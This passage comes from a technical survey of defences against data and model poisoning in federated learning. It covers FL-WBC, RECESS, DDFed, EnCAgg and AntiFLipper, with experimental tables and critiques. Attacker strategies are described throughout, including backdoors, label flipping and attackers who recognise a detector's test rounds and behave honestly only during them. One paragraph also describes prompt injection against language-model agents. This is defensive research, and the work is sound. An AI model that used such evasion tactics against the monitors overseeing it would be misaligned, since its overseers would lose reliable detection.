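where $w_0$ is the starting model and $w^*$ the best one. The constants $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the loss and the number of local steps. The noise enters through $Q$ and $C$, which grow with $s^2$. The gap still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so noise slows training down without preventing it from converging. The proof appears to understate the slowdown, because it counts the noise as $s^2$ in total, whereas independent noise in $d$ parameters can add up to $d\,s^2$.

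This convergence guarantee requires the gradients to have limited size and variance, the learning rate to fall during training, and each client's loss to be smooth and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction, with no flat ones, so honest training would eventually remove the effect of any attack even without the defence. The guarantee therefore does not cover the situation for which Sun and colleagues designed the defence, or the neural networks in their experiments, whose losses are not convex.

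### Recovery in the experiments

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, five of them malicious. Each round had a one in ten chance of being an attack round, in which all five attackers and five honest clients took part. The attackers shared the same one or ten images with false labels, and trained on normal data too so that the model would still work on other images. In the non-IID tests, they sorted the images by label, split them into 200 blocks and gave each client two.

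The team counted the model as recovered from one false image once its confidence in the false label fell below 50 per cent. For ten false images, its accuracy on the false labels had to fall below its normal error rate.

| False images | Client data | Rounds to recovery | Accuracy lost on the normal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IID | 1 | under 5% |
| 1 | Non-IID | up to 5 | under 5% |
| 1 | Non-IID | up to 2 | under 15% |
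| 10 | IID | 1 | under 3% |
| 10 | Non-IID | 1 | under 10% |

With one false image, neither the median nor the trimmed mean recovered within ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80 per cent of the values. With ten images, the median needed five to eight rounds. Differential privacy, which limits the size of updates and adds noise to every parameter, needed more than five rounds on IID data and more than ten on non-IID data to recover while reducing accuracy by less than 5 per cent. This comparison supports confining noise to flat directions, since the two methods differ mainly in where they add noise.

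Quick recovery on non-IID data could reduce accuracy by up to 15 per cent, so the abstract understates the loss when it calls it nearly zero. The 50 per cent criterion is also lenient, because with ten classes a false label at 45 per cent confidence may still be the model's top prediction. Recovery within five rounds leaves the model exposed when attacks recur. If attacks occur in one round out of ten, about 41 per cent of rounds fall on an attack or within the four rounds after it, so a server that stopped training at a random moment would often keep a poisoned model.

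FL-WBC can run alongside a defence on the server, such as the median. This combination recovered in one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, and reduced accuracy by less than 7 per cent. Sun and colleagues argue that no attacker can adapt to FL-WBC, because the noise is random and the attacker knows neither the honest clients' data nor which clients will take part next, but they did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could attack again after each recovery, or attack in the last round, without predicting the noise.

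These tests resemble label flipping, but the attackers mislabelled only one or ten chosen images and also changed the training objective, which is why Sun and colleagues call the attack model poisoning. A client that relabels all its 7s as 1s contradicts every honest client that has correctly labelled 7s. Much of its effect should therefore lie in directions that honest training corrects, which would fit the recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw when label flipping stopped early. One mislabelled image contradicts very little in the honest data, so its effect can persist more easily. Sun and colleagues found the effect of ten images easier to clear than that of one. FL-WBC may therefore add little against an ordinary label flip that has ended. If the flip continues, the attackers undo part of the repair each time they take part.

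### LeadFL and later repair methods

*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) also has clients defend themselves, but through an extra term in the loss that each client minimises. It addresses attacks that come in bursts, where the number of malicious clients varies sharply from round to round and can exceed the maximum assumed by defences such as Krum.

Zhu and colleagues say the extra term nullifies the Hessian. Under the formula for $\delta_t$ above, however, a Hessian of zero would preserve an attack, because every factor $\mathbf{1}-\eta H$ would equal the identity. These factors have to shrink for the attack to fade, so they probably mean a penalty on the factors. Such a penalty would act directly on the attack's persistence, whereas FL-WBC relies on random movement.

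LeadFL was tested together with server-side defences against targeted attacks and backdoors. A backdoor attack trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden mark, and backdoor accuracy is the share of marked inputs for which this works. LeadFL frequently reduced backdoor accuracy from more than 75 per cent to less than 10 per cent, on both IID and non-IID data. It always reduced accuracy on the main task less than the other client-side defences in the comparison did. Like FL-WBC, it comes with a convergence analysis and a robustness guarantee. LeadFL's guarantee is expressed as a certified radius, which is the size of the largest disturbance it covers.

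Later work has continued to move repair to the clients. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) combines adversarial learning with patches to the model, and reports lower backdoor accuracy than with LFighter and two other defences. The tests used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are easy datasets. Repair can also happen on the server, as in FedRecover, which *Decoding FL Defenses* classes as recovery after an attack, separate from defences that act during training.

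Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that repair methods often lose a lot of accuracy because the parameters that carry a backdoor are deeply entangled with those that carry the main task. FL-WBC works best when the two sets of parameters are separate, because its noise can then disturb the backdoor without harming the main task. Its accuracy losses on non-IID data suggest that they are not fully separate. Fed-CBE, the method Li, Shen and colleagues propose, periodically resets alternating layers of the network on the clients, partly to break up attacks that build up gradually over many rounds. This removes more than adding noise to selected parameters would, and clients then have to relearn any useful information those layers contained.

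### How RECESS tests a client

*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tries to distinguish attackers from honest clients with rare data, because passive inspection often confuses the two. It does this by comparing each client with itself. Like AdaAggRL, RECESS relies on honest clients being steadier than attackers, but it checks how steady the direction of their updates is. An attacker who calculates a harmful update from other clients' updates may change direction sharply when the situation changes.

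A test takes one round, during which the server suspends normal training. For each client, the server takes the last update that client sent, scales it to a length of 1, and adds noise to the first tenth of its numbers, which turns its direction by up to about 18 degrees. It sends the client this altered update, a different query for each client, as though it were the group's combined update. The client applies it, trains on its own data and returns a new update.

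Yan and colleagues then compute the abnormality of the response as

$$\alpha=-\frac{S}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the response, $\lVert g\rVert$ is its length and $S$ is the cosine similarity between the response and the query. A response that points away from the query makes $S$ negative and therefore has a positive abnormality.

The formula is wrong for these responses. If $S$ is −0.5, a response of length 1 has an abnormality of 0.5 and a response of length 10 has only 0.05, although a longer update in the wrong direction does more harm. The longer technical report by Yan and colleagues corrects this by multiplying by the length instead of dividing when $S$ is negative, which gives 0.5 and 5, but its pseudocode still contains the original formula.

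In the earlier two-number example, an honest client with many 1s and few 7s sent (0.2, 0.9), and negative selection flagged it. If the client answers this test with (0.3, 0.8), the cosine similarity between its two updates is 0.99 (leaving out the server's noise), so it passes. An attacker that calculates its updates from other clients' updates might first send (−0.9, −0.4) and then answer with (0.7, −0.2). The similarity is −0.77, so the server treats it as suspicious.

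The server excludes a client only when it has lost all its trust, so one odd response is not enough. Each client starts with a trust score of 1, and each test changes it by −0.1 times the abnormality. An attacker with an abnormality of 1 in every test is therefore excluded after ten tests. To stop attackers from regaining trust quickly, the server raises the score only after a period of good behaviour, such as ten rounds in a row. Until a client is excluded, its weight grows exponentially with its trust score, but a client with almost no trust left still has more than a third of the weight of one with a score of 1.

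RECESS resembles vaccination only loosely. A vaccine uses a harmless antigen to create immune memory, but RECESS stores no pattern of any attack, so it is no better prepared for a new attacker than it was for the first. It sends its harmless stimulus to the clients under suspicion, which makes it more like the tuberculin skin test, in which a doctor injects a small amount of protein and judges from the reaction whether the patient carries tuberculosis.

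### RECESS against model poisoning

Yan and colleagues support the test with a proof that a malicious update varies more than any honest one when the server perturbs what the clients receive. The proof assumes that the attacker uses honest updates to calculate the malicious one by optimisation. One step also replaces the variance of a maximum with the largest of the variances, and these are not equal in general. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, as with FL-WBC.

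The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. Twenty per cent of the clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers knew the honest clients' updates. DnC is a defence that finds outlying updates with a spectral method. The tailored attack optimises its updates against a known aggregation rule. Min-Max keeps each malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum sets a similar limit on the sum of squared distances from the honest updates.

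| Attack | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | DnC | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 65.5% |
| ALIE | 64.4% | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Optimised updates | 50.7% | 60.8% | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Tailored | 22.8% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Min-Max | 37.1% | 52.3% | 55.8% | 62.0% |
| Min-Sum | 42.7% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% |

RECESS has its largest lead when attackers are hardest to tell apart from honest clients, as one would expect from a method that does not compare clients with one another. The trimmed mean did better than RECESS under ALIE, however. On FEMNIST, whose data are naturally non-IID, RECESS reached 81.5 per cent under the tailored attack, compared with 76.2 for FLTrust and 36.6 for DnC. Unlike FLTrust, RECESS needs no clean dataset on the server.

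The technical report also compares RECESS with FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its history and flags clients whose updates differ from the prediction. The two methods were almost equal on IID data against optimised updates (63.8 and 63.9 per cent). On strongly non-IID data under Min-Max, RECESS reached 58.4 per cent and FLDetector 1.8 per cent. The report does not explain why FLDetector scored so far below the 10 per cent or so that random guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The other results still suggest that sending a query reveals more than watching a client's history, at least against these attacks.

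### Attackers who recognise the test

The server builds the query from the client's own last update, which gives an attacker a way to recognise it. Yan and colleagues tested attackers who compared each message they received with their own last update and with an estimate of the group's combined update. Such an attacker can behave honestly during tests and attack in the other rounds. The rule as printed has the attacker poison when the message resembles its own last update, which looks like a mistake because that resemblance indicates a test. The results are for FEMNIST, with attackers who knew the honest updates.

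| Number of test rounds | Ordinary attack | Attack that avoids tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 100 | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| 200 | 81.1% | 80.1% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that this attack has little effect on final accuracy. That is true with 100 or 200 tests, but not with ten, which they call sufficient for most cases. Training on FEMNIST took 1,500 rounds, so 200 tests would use more than an eighth of them. The server can make tests harder to recognise by adding more noise to the query, but it then detects fewer attackers. The limit of 18 degrees is a compromise between disguising the tests and detecting attackers.

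The RECESS paper also considers attackers who build up trust before striking. One of its replies is that clients in real deployments often take part only once, so an attacker has no spare rounds for good behaviour. But this argument counts at least as much against RECESS, because the server cannot test a client over ten rounds if that client appears only once.

### Why a label-flipping client can pass

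A client that flips the same labels in every round is as consistent as an honest one, so RECESS has the same weakness as AdaAggRL. In the two-number example, the client that relabelled its 7s as 1s sent (−0.6, 0.5). If it answers the test with (−0.5, 0.6), the similarity is 0.98, almost the same as for the honest client with few 7s, so the comparison that protects clients with unusual data also protects this attacker.

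Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) rely on a related distinction in *FedREDefense*. They found that a server can use a small amount of distilled data to approximately reconstruct an update from real training, but not one an attacker constructed by hand. Their defence filters out clients whose updates it cannot reconstruct well. A label-flipping client really does train, so there is reason to expect it would pass this test too.

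The NeurIPS paper on RECESS reports tests only of model poisoning, but the technical report includes label flipping. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, RECESS raised accuracy only slightly, from 41.5 per cent with plain averaging to 44.2 per cent. An attack with enlarged backdoor updates succeeded every time against RECESS alone. Yan and colleagues then replaced the trust-weighted average with the coordinate-wise median, which raised accuracy under label flipping to 61.5 per cent and stopped the backdoor. They present this as a success for RECESS, but they do not report how the median performed without it in these two tests, so the median may account for most of the improvement.

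## What must be true of the attacker and the system for these defences to work?

RECESS assumes that attackers change direction when tested. The most common assumption among other defences is that attackers are in the minority.

### An honest majority in every round

Suppose again that ten clients have equal amounts of data, and that honest clients push a parameter by +1 while clients with flipped labels push it by −1. If six of the ten have flipped labels, the plain average is

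$$\frac{4\times 1-6\times 1}{10}=-0.2$$

and the model moves slowly in the wrong direction. A defence that learns "self" from the majority makes this worse. It takes the six poisoned updates as normal and rejects the four honest ones as foreign, so the average becomes −1. The coordinate-wise median is also −1. If the server then stores the honest updates as attack signatures, it may go on rejecting honest clients after the attackers have become a minority again.

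*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on MNIST in which three defences did worse than plain averaging, which offers no defence. Sixty per cent of clients were malicious and used ALIE, an attack that keeps their updates within the normal range. Plain averaging reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 per cent for the trimmed mean, 72.0 for the median and 68.1 for Krum.

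Honest clients must also be the majority in each round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 4 per cent of rounds and make up at least half in about 14 per cent. Over 200 rounds, a malicious majority would occur about eight times. The server can do without an honest majority only if it has another reference for honest behaviour, such as clean data or a few clients it knows to be honest.

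### A server that can see each update

Local updates can reveal private training data, so secure aggregation, as *CQSA* (2026) defines it, lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. Clients can hide their individual updates with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two clients secretly agree on a mask of 5.3. An honest client with an update of +1 adds the mask and sends 6.3. A client with flipped labels and an update of −1 subtracts the mask and sends −6.3. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct sum, 0, but it cannot tell which client pushed the parameter down.

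With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot measure the distances that Krum needs, compare an update with a stored signature or reduce one client's weight. Most of the defences described so far could not work under this restriction, but FL-WBC still could because honest clients add its noise themselves.

DDFed (Dual Defense Federated Learning), presented at NeurIPS in 2024, tries to combine encryption with filtering. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Defense*, use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It handles addition and multiplication well, but not the division and comparison that a similarity filter normally needs. DDFed therefore gives those steps to the clients:

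1. Each client scales its local model to a length of 1, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server multiplies the last layer of each local model with the last layer of the previous global model, number by number, and adds up the products. Because the clients have already done the scaling, the result is a cosine similarity, still encrypted. The server also adds noise so that clients cannot work out one another's data from the scores.
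3. Every client decrypts all the scores, selects the clients that score above the mean and sends its selection to the server.
4. The server follows the majority vote, averages the selected models in encrypted form and returns the result for the clients to decrypt.

Honest clients also limit the size of the global model's parameters before training again. Xu and colleagues tested DDFed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with three kinds of model poisoning and 30 per cent malicious clients. Only DDFed and median aggregation with a similar limit lost little accuracy when malicious clients enlarged their updates. Under the ALIE attack, DDFed could need 10 to 20 rounds to recover. A round took about 12 seconds instead of 10, but the network had only 225,000 parameters, and encrypting one with millions would take longer.

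DDFed needs an honest majority both for the global model it uses as a reference and for the vote. The mean threshold also excludes some clients in every round unless all scores are equal. All clients hold the same decryption key, so a server that colluded with one of them could read everyone's model. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier designs for a similar weakness, their reliance on two servers that do not collude. The tests did not include label flipping, although DDFed examines the layer where a flip is easiest to see.

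*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) includes label flipping and non-IID data in its threat model. It uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one chosen calculation but not the data behind it. The clients create this key together, so they need not trust an outside party with it. The server projects each layer of a local model onto the same layer of the global model, then groups clients by the results and filters out suspicious ones. Lu reports better privacy, robustness and efficiency than earlier methods.

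In *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, Nguyen and Thai (2022) moved attack detection to the clients. They used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data that make it true. The server can then identify poisoned updates without reading them.

### A server that follows the protocol

DDFed and SRFed protect clients from a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer their private data. A dishonest server could exclude any client, or ignore the updates and return its own model, and a detector on the server can't prevent this because the server controls it.

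Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, let clients check the server's sum of their models. In a simplified example, two clients have the local models (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the server returns the sum (4, 3). The clients use a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, to derive a random vector from that sum, say (2, 5). Each client multiplies each number in its model by the matching number in the vector and adds the products, which gives 12 for the first client and 11 for the second. These add up to 23, and the same calculation on the server's sum also gives 23, so the check succeeds.

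If the server returns (4, 4) instead, the fingerprint changes and so does the vector. If the new vector is (3, 1), the clients get 5 and 10, which sum to 15, but the server's result gives 16. The vector depends on the result the server returns, so the server cannot tailor a forgery to it in advance.

The check assumes that clients do not upload false information, an assumption that model poisoners violate. Liao and colleagues point out that robust aggregation instead assumes clients may upload false information, and relies on the server.

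*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) allows for both a dishonest server and malicious clients, provided that no more than half the clients are malicious. Each client publishes a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it. The server excludes updates whose direction differs too much from that of the sum of all updates, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it applied this rule correctly. In the paper's poisoning tests, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points on average, and a proof took minutes to produce and check.

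The server in this design sees all updates unencrypted. Lesaignoux and colleagues did not address privacy from the server because covering it along with malicious clients and a dishonest server would have been too much for one article. Their proofs also hide which clients the server excluded, so attackers cannot learn from rejections how to pass next time. But honest clients cannot find out that they were excluded either, so they cannot object.

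### Clean data or a clean start

A server that learns normal behaviour from poisoned updates will accept the attack, as the example of negative selection showed. Similarly, an animal exposed to foreign cells before birth may later tolerate them as its own.

FLTrust avoids this with a clean dataset on the server. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect the server's data to match the clients' data, since the server cannot see them. However, *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) argues that a small dataset can help to identify harmful updates even if its data are artificial or differ from the clients' data. According to the paper, filtering out these updates can restore an honest majority when more than half of the clients are malicious. The server's data must still be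 free of poison and relevant to the attack. For example, a dataset with no 7s would not expose a client that relabels 7s as 1s.

Dou and colleagues propose SafeFL, in which the server creates its own test data. During the first rounds, the server groups similar local models, treats the largest group as honest and averages it. It then generates artificial examples so that a new network trained on them would learn in much the same way as the global model did in those rounds. Later, the server runs each local model on these examples and treats an unusually high loss as a sign of poisoning.

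SafeFL requires an honest majority at the start of training instead of clean data. If attackers form the largest group in those rounds, the artificial examples will reflect their behaviour, and honest models may have the high loss. One version of SafeFL flags every client whose loss is at or above the median, so it flags about half the clients regardless of how many are malicious. The other version avoids this problem by grouping clients by their loss.

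### Clients with stable identities

Trust scores work only if clients cannot easily replace their identities. A signature store does not have this requirement, but both defences are unsafe if one attacker can create many clients. In a federation of 100 honest clients, an attacker who registers 101 false ones has a majority without breaking into any device.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes fake clients from compromised ones. A compromised client is a real participant's device that an attacker has taken over, for example with malware. It has real data and an established identity, but taking it over is expensive. A fake client is an account or simulated device that the attacker created. One computer can run many fake clients with free software that imitates Android phones, but they have no real data. The paper adds a hybrid case, in which the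 attacker compromises a few devices and uses their data to generate artificial data for many fake clients.

A fake client can flip labels only if the attacker supplies it with labelled examples, whereas a compromised phone or hospital already has them. The compromised client also has a good record from before the attack, which protects it for a while under any defence that keeps running trust scores.

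FoolsGold compares clients' past updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. It assumes that clients controlled by one attacker will all push the model in the same direction. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) classes it as a defence against Sybil attacks. A single compromised hospital would not stand out, because there would be no other malicious clients for its updates to resemble.

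### How many clients are likely to be malicious?

According to Mozaffari and colleagues, studies of compromised clients typically assume that less than 1 per cent of clients are malicious, while studies of fake clients assume more than 10 per cent.

The argument that an attacker would control only a small share of devices rests on the cost of compromising them in the largest deployments. Google's keyboard app Gboard and Apple's assistant Siri have protections against fake accounts and botnets, so an attacker would have to take over real devices. In a federation of a million phones, controlling even 1 per cent would mean taking over 10,000.

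A high share of compromised participants is more plausible in less protected systems. Applications built on third-party code may admit fake clients, and social networks already contain many fake accounts. Attackers can also buy access to hacked cameras and routers. In small federations, the share can be high because one participant is a large fraction of the total. If one of five hospitals has corrupted records, the share is 20 per cent.

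The share of clients that are attackers also determines how much false alarms matter. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest clients.

| Malicious clients among 1,000 | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | about 50 | about 85% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 35 | about 11% |

Even if a detector performs well in tests with 30 per cent attackers, most of the clients it penalised in a large, well-protected system would therefore be honest. The tests of AdaAggRL, RECESS and DDFed used 20 or 30 per cent attackers, a share closer to that of an open platform or a small consortium than to Gboard's. Mozaffari and colleagues report that deployed applications used only plain averaging to combine client updates.

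### Honest clients that resemble one another

Krum and most clustering defences assume that honest updates lie close together. This assumption often fails with non-IID data, so Krum could reject an honest client for being different. FoolsGold assumes instead that honest clients differ and attackers are alike, so it could penalise honest clients whose data are similar. A designer has to know roughly how varied the clients' data are before choosing between these defences.

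Zhang and colleagues observe that malicious updates tend to resemble one another more than honest ones do, and that malicious updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ among themselves. A method that trusts dense clusters may therefore accept coordinated attackers and discard scattered honest clients. The difference between malicious and honest updates may also be small for label flipping, since the attacker trains correctly on most of its data.

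### Attackers who change their behaviour

Many tests keep the number of attackers and their behaviour constant. Zhang and colleagues consider clients that choose each round whether to send a poisoned or an honest update, partly to gain trust. A defence that always discards the smaller of two groups will then remove honest clients in rounds with no attack and keep the attackers in rounds when most clients attack.

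EnCAgg (Enhanced Clustering Aggregation) requires at least two clients that are known for certain to be honest. In each round, the server reduces every update to the two dimensions in which the updates differ most. It uses the distance between two trusted clients as a radius and groups updates within that radius of one another into clusters. It treats the cluster that contains the trusted pair, or the one nearest to the pair, as honest. It also limits how far a cluster member can be from a trusted client, which stops attackers from forming a chain that links them to the honest cluster.

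Some honest clients with unusual data will fall just outside the honest cluster. To include them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the cluster's edge, and the server repeats the clustering with these points added. If the points connect an outlying client to the cluster, the server accepts that client's update. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the accepted updates with equal weights.

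The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Min-Max attack. FLGuardian is another clustering defence, which examines the network layer by layer.

| Defence | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.3% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 80.1% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 80.6% | 80.4% |

EnCAgg's advantage is small with few attackers and very large with many, as expected of a defence that does not rely on the majority. On a news recommendation task it still worked when 80 per cent of clients were malicious. The percentage of malicious clients is only an upper limit on the percentage of poisoned updates, because malicious clients sometimes behave honestly. If 60 per cent of clients were malicious and each attacked in half its rounds, 30 per cent of updates would be poisoned in an average round. All the attacks were model poisoning.

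EnCAgg's result also depends heavily on the trusted clients. An attacker who compromised one of them could influence both the radius and the choice of cluster. If the trusted clients had very similar data, the radius could be too small to include honest clients with rare data. EnCAgg does not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to inspect every update.

Attackers who know the defence are a harder test still, because they can search for harmful updates that pass its checks. Designers must expect such attackers once a method is public. Dou and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the aggregation rule and all local models. Xu and colleagues did not test DDFed against the most recent attacks, because they wanted to see whether existing defences still work under encryption.

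Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test with attackers who knew EnCAgg's rule and the honest clients' updates. EnCAgg reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent malicious clients and 94.7 per cent with 60 per cent. The paper does not name the dataset, but the figures are too high for its CIFAR-10 model and fit MNIST. On MNIST, EnCAgg had stayed near 98 per cent when 60 per cent of clients were attackers without this knowledge, so the knowledge lowered accuracy by about three points.

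With 60 per cent informed attackers, the other defences reached only 70 to 76 per cent. The comparison favours these defences in one respect, because the attackers designed their updates to get past EnCAgg. With 10 per cent informed attackers, plain averaging still reached 95.5 per cent, which suggests the attack was too weak at that level to show much about any of the defences.

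## How well do immune-inspired defences withstand label flipping in tests?

No complete immune-inspired defence for federated learning appears to have a published test against label flipping, so it is not known how well one would work. Researchers have tested some of the parts, as well as newer defences not inspired by biology. The results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the attack and what they measured.

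### The usual test

Researchers simulate the whole federation on one computer. They divide a labelled dataset among the clients, choose some clients as attackers, flip those clients' labels and train the global model. They repeat the training with no attack, with plain averaging and with other defences, and compare the models on test images that no client has trained on.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical setup in *AntiFLipper*. They simulated 100 clients for 200 rounds on MNIST and 20 clients for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. Every client took part in every round, and 40 per cent were malicious. In one version, they distributed the images at random, and in the other they used a Dirichlet distribution to split each class among the clients in random proportions. A parameter controls how uneven the proportions are. At 0.1, a few clients receive most of the images of a class,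 and at 100 all clients receive nearly equal numbers. Rahman and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the split moderately uneven.

The kind of label flip matters as much as the share of clients that attack. Suppose 20 per cent of clients relabel all their 7s as 1s. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, only 2 per cent of all labels are false. If the model's accuracy on 7s then falls from 95 to 45 per cent, that alone lowers its overall accuracy by only five percentage points.

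Two further measures, source-class accuracy and attack success rate, show the damage more clearly. Source-class accuracy is recall on the attacked class. The attack success rate is the share of true 7s that the model classifies as 1, as the attacker intended. The table gives invented results for 1,000 test images of a 7. In the last column, the defence has excluded the attackers along with most of the honest clients that hold 7s.

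| | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, over-strict defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as 7 | 950 | 450 | 450 |
| Read as 1 | 10 | 500 | 20 |
| Read as another digit | 40 | 50 | 530 |
| Source-class accuracy | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 50% | 2% |

With the over-strict defence, the model classifies 7s no better than it would with no defence, even though the defence looks excellent by attack success rate. Source-class accuracy shows this failure but not whether the attack or the defence caused it, so a test needs both measures. It also needs the first column as a baseline, because even a model that nobody has attacked misclassifies some 7s as 1s. Tolpegin and colleagues therefore counted how often a model trained without attackers made the same mistake.

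*Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* reports a targeted poisoning attack on a model that classifies irregularities in the power supply. Without a defence, accuracy on one class was close to zero. With a median-based defence, it was about 93 per cent when between 10 and 40 per cent of clients were malicious.

### Why flipped labels may do little harm

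Label flipping sometimes barely affects an undefended model, as in the SwarmShield test on CIFAR-10, so such tests provide little evidence of how well a defence works.

Part of the reason lies in how a classifier learns from contradictory labels. Suppose a share $q$ of all 7s carries the label "1" and the rest carry the correct label. If the model gives an image of a 7 the probability $p$ for "7" and $1-p$ for "1", its average loss on these images is

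$$L(p)=-(1-q)\ln p-q\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p=1-q$, so with 20 per cent false labels, the best model gives "7" a probability of 0.8 and "1" a probability of 0.2. It is less confident than before, but its top answer is still "7". In theory, accuracy suffers only when more than half of the 7s have the wrong label.

This calculation treats federated averaging as if it were training on everyone's pooled data, with every client taking part. Real federations differ in two ways that help the attacker. First, a server may select only a few clients per round, so attackers can outnumber honest clients in some rounds even when they are a minority overall.

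The second is that client data differ, so attackers can hold most of the examples of one class even when most clients are honest. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and only 30 clients, including all 20 attackers, have any 7s. If these 30 clients hold equal numbers of 7s and the attackers relabel theirs as 1s, two thirds of the 7s in the federation are mislabelled. The model then fits the data best by classifying 7s as 1s, although 80 of the 100 clients are honest.

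These conditions may explain why label flipping reduced recall to zero in one of the tests by Tolpegin and colleagues but did no visible harm in others. They are also why any test needs to include the undefended model.

### The missing test of a complete immune system

A complete immune-inspired defence would identify antigens in the local updates, store a memory of past attacks and use both to set each client's weight. As of October 2026, no published system appears to do all three in federated learning, although one may exist under a different name.

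The closest proposal, *Preventing model poisoning through artificial immune networks*, reports no results. Despite their immunological names, FL-WBC and RECESS have neither detectors nor a store of attack signatures. RECESS on its own did little against label flipping.

The immune-inspired systems that do have a memory defend against altered inputs instead of label flipping. RAILS protects a trained model against altered images. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* uses cloning, mutation, selection and memory to produce an "antibody", a specially designed noise pattern, for each image. Neither system has to evaluate clients or combine local models.

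*AgentAntibody* (2026) protects language-model agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Across three benchmarks and four underlying models, attacks succeeded less often as the system's memory filled through use. This supports the general idea that a defence can learn from earlier attacks. But the defence can inspect an injected instruction directly, whereas a federated server can observe only the indirect effect of false labels on a local model.

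Other immune-inspired algorithms are based on danger theory, which the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994. According to this theory, the immune system responds to signs of damage, such as substances released by dying cells, and not simply to whatever is foreign. The algorithms imitate dendritic cells, which collect signals from tissue and pass them to T cells. Each artificial cell gathers danger signals and safe signals over its lifetime, and the balance between them determines whether the cell raises an alarm.

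*A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* surveys immune-inspired methods for finding faulty sensors. Its related work includes a distributed network intrusion detector from 2005 that combined negative selection with clonal selection. Combining immune mechanisms in a distributed system is therefore not new, but these systems do not train a shared model.

A defence based on danger theory would be less likely than negative selection to flag an honest client with rare data. Negative selection flags such a client because its update looks foreign. A danger theory defence would also require a sign of damage, such as a fall in accuracy on one class after the server had included the update. However, the server would need correctly labelled test images of every class to detect the damage, and it often has none.

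Testing the parts separately cannot show how a complete system would perform, because the parts affect one another. If the detector repeatedly flags the same honest client, memory reinforces the mistake and adaptive weighting reduces that client's influence. Combining the parts could therefore work worse than using the detector alone. To check this, researchers would have to test the full system and then retest it with one part removed at a time.

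A defence's memory of attack signatures needs a separate test, because a steady attack reveals little about its value. Some clients could relabel 7s as 1s from round 50 to round 60 and then stop. In round 100, different clients could begin the same flip. If the server caught them sooner than the first group, and a copy of the system without memory did not, the memory would have helped. A third group could relabel 7s as 9s to test whether the memory also helps against related attacks. The federation should include honest clients with few or no 7s throughout, so that researchers can count how many the server excludes because of the stored signatures.

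### AntiFLipper

Several defences from 2025 address label flipping directly and provide baselines for an immune-inspired system to beat. AntiFLipper, which Rahman and colleagues designed for this attack alone, has each client test the current global model on the client's own training data and report the accuracy, rather than examining local updates. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the predictions of a model that has learned mostly from honest clients won't match the false labels.

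The server compares each report with the average over all clients it has not excluded. Each client $j$ starts with a trust of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients, and the server updates this trust by

$$\tau_j\leftarrow\tau_j\pm\eta\,(a_j-\bar a)^2$$

where $a_j$ is the reported accuracy, $\bar a$ is the average and $\eta$ is 0.1. The sign is negative for clients below the average and positive for the others. The server sets negative trust values to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one and uses them as weights. From the third round on, it also counts how often each client's trust is below 0.0005. After six such rounds, it excludes the client permanently.

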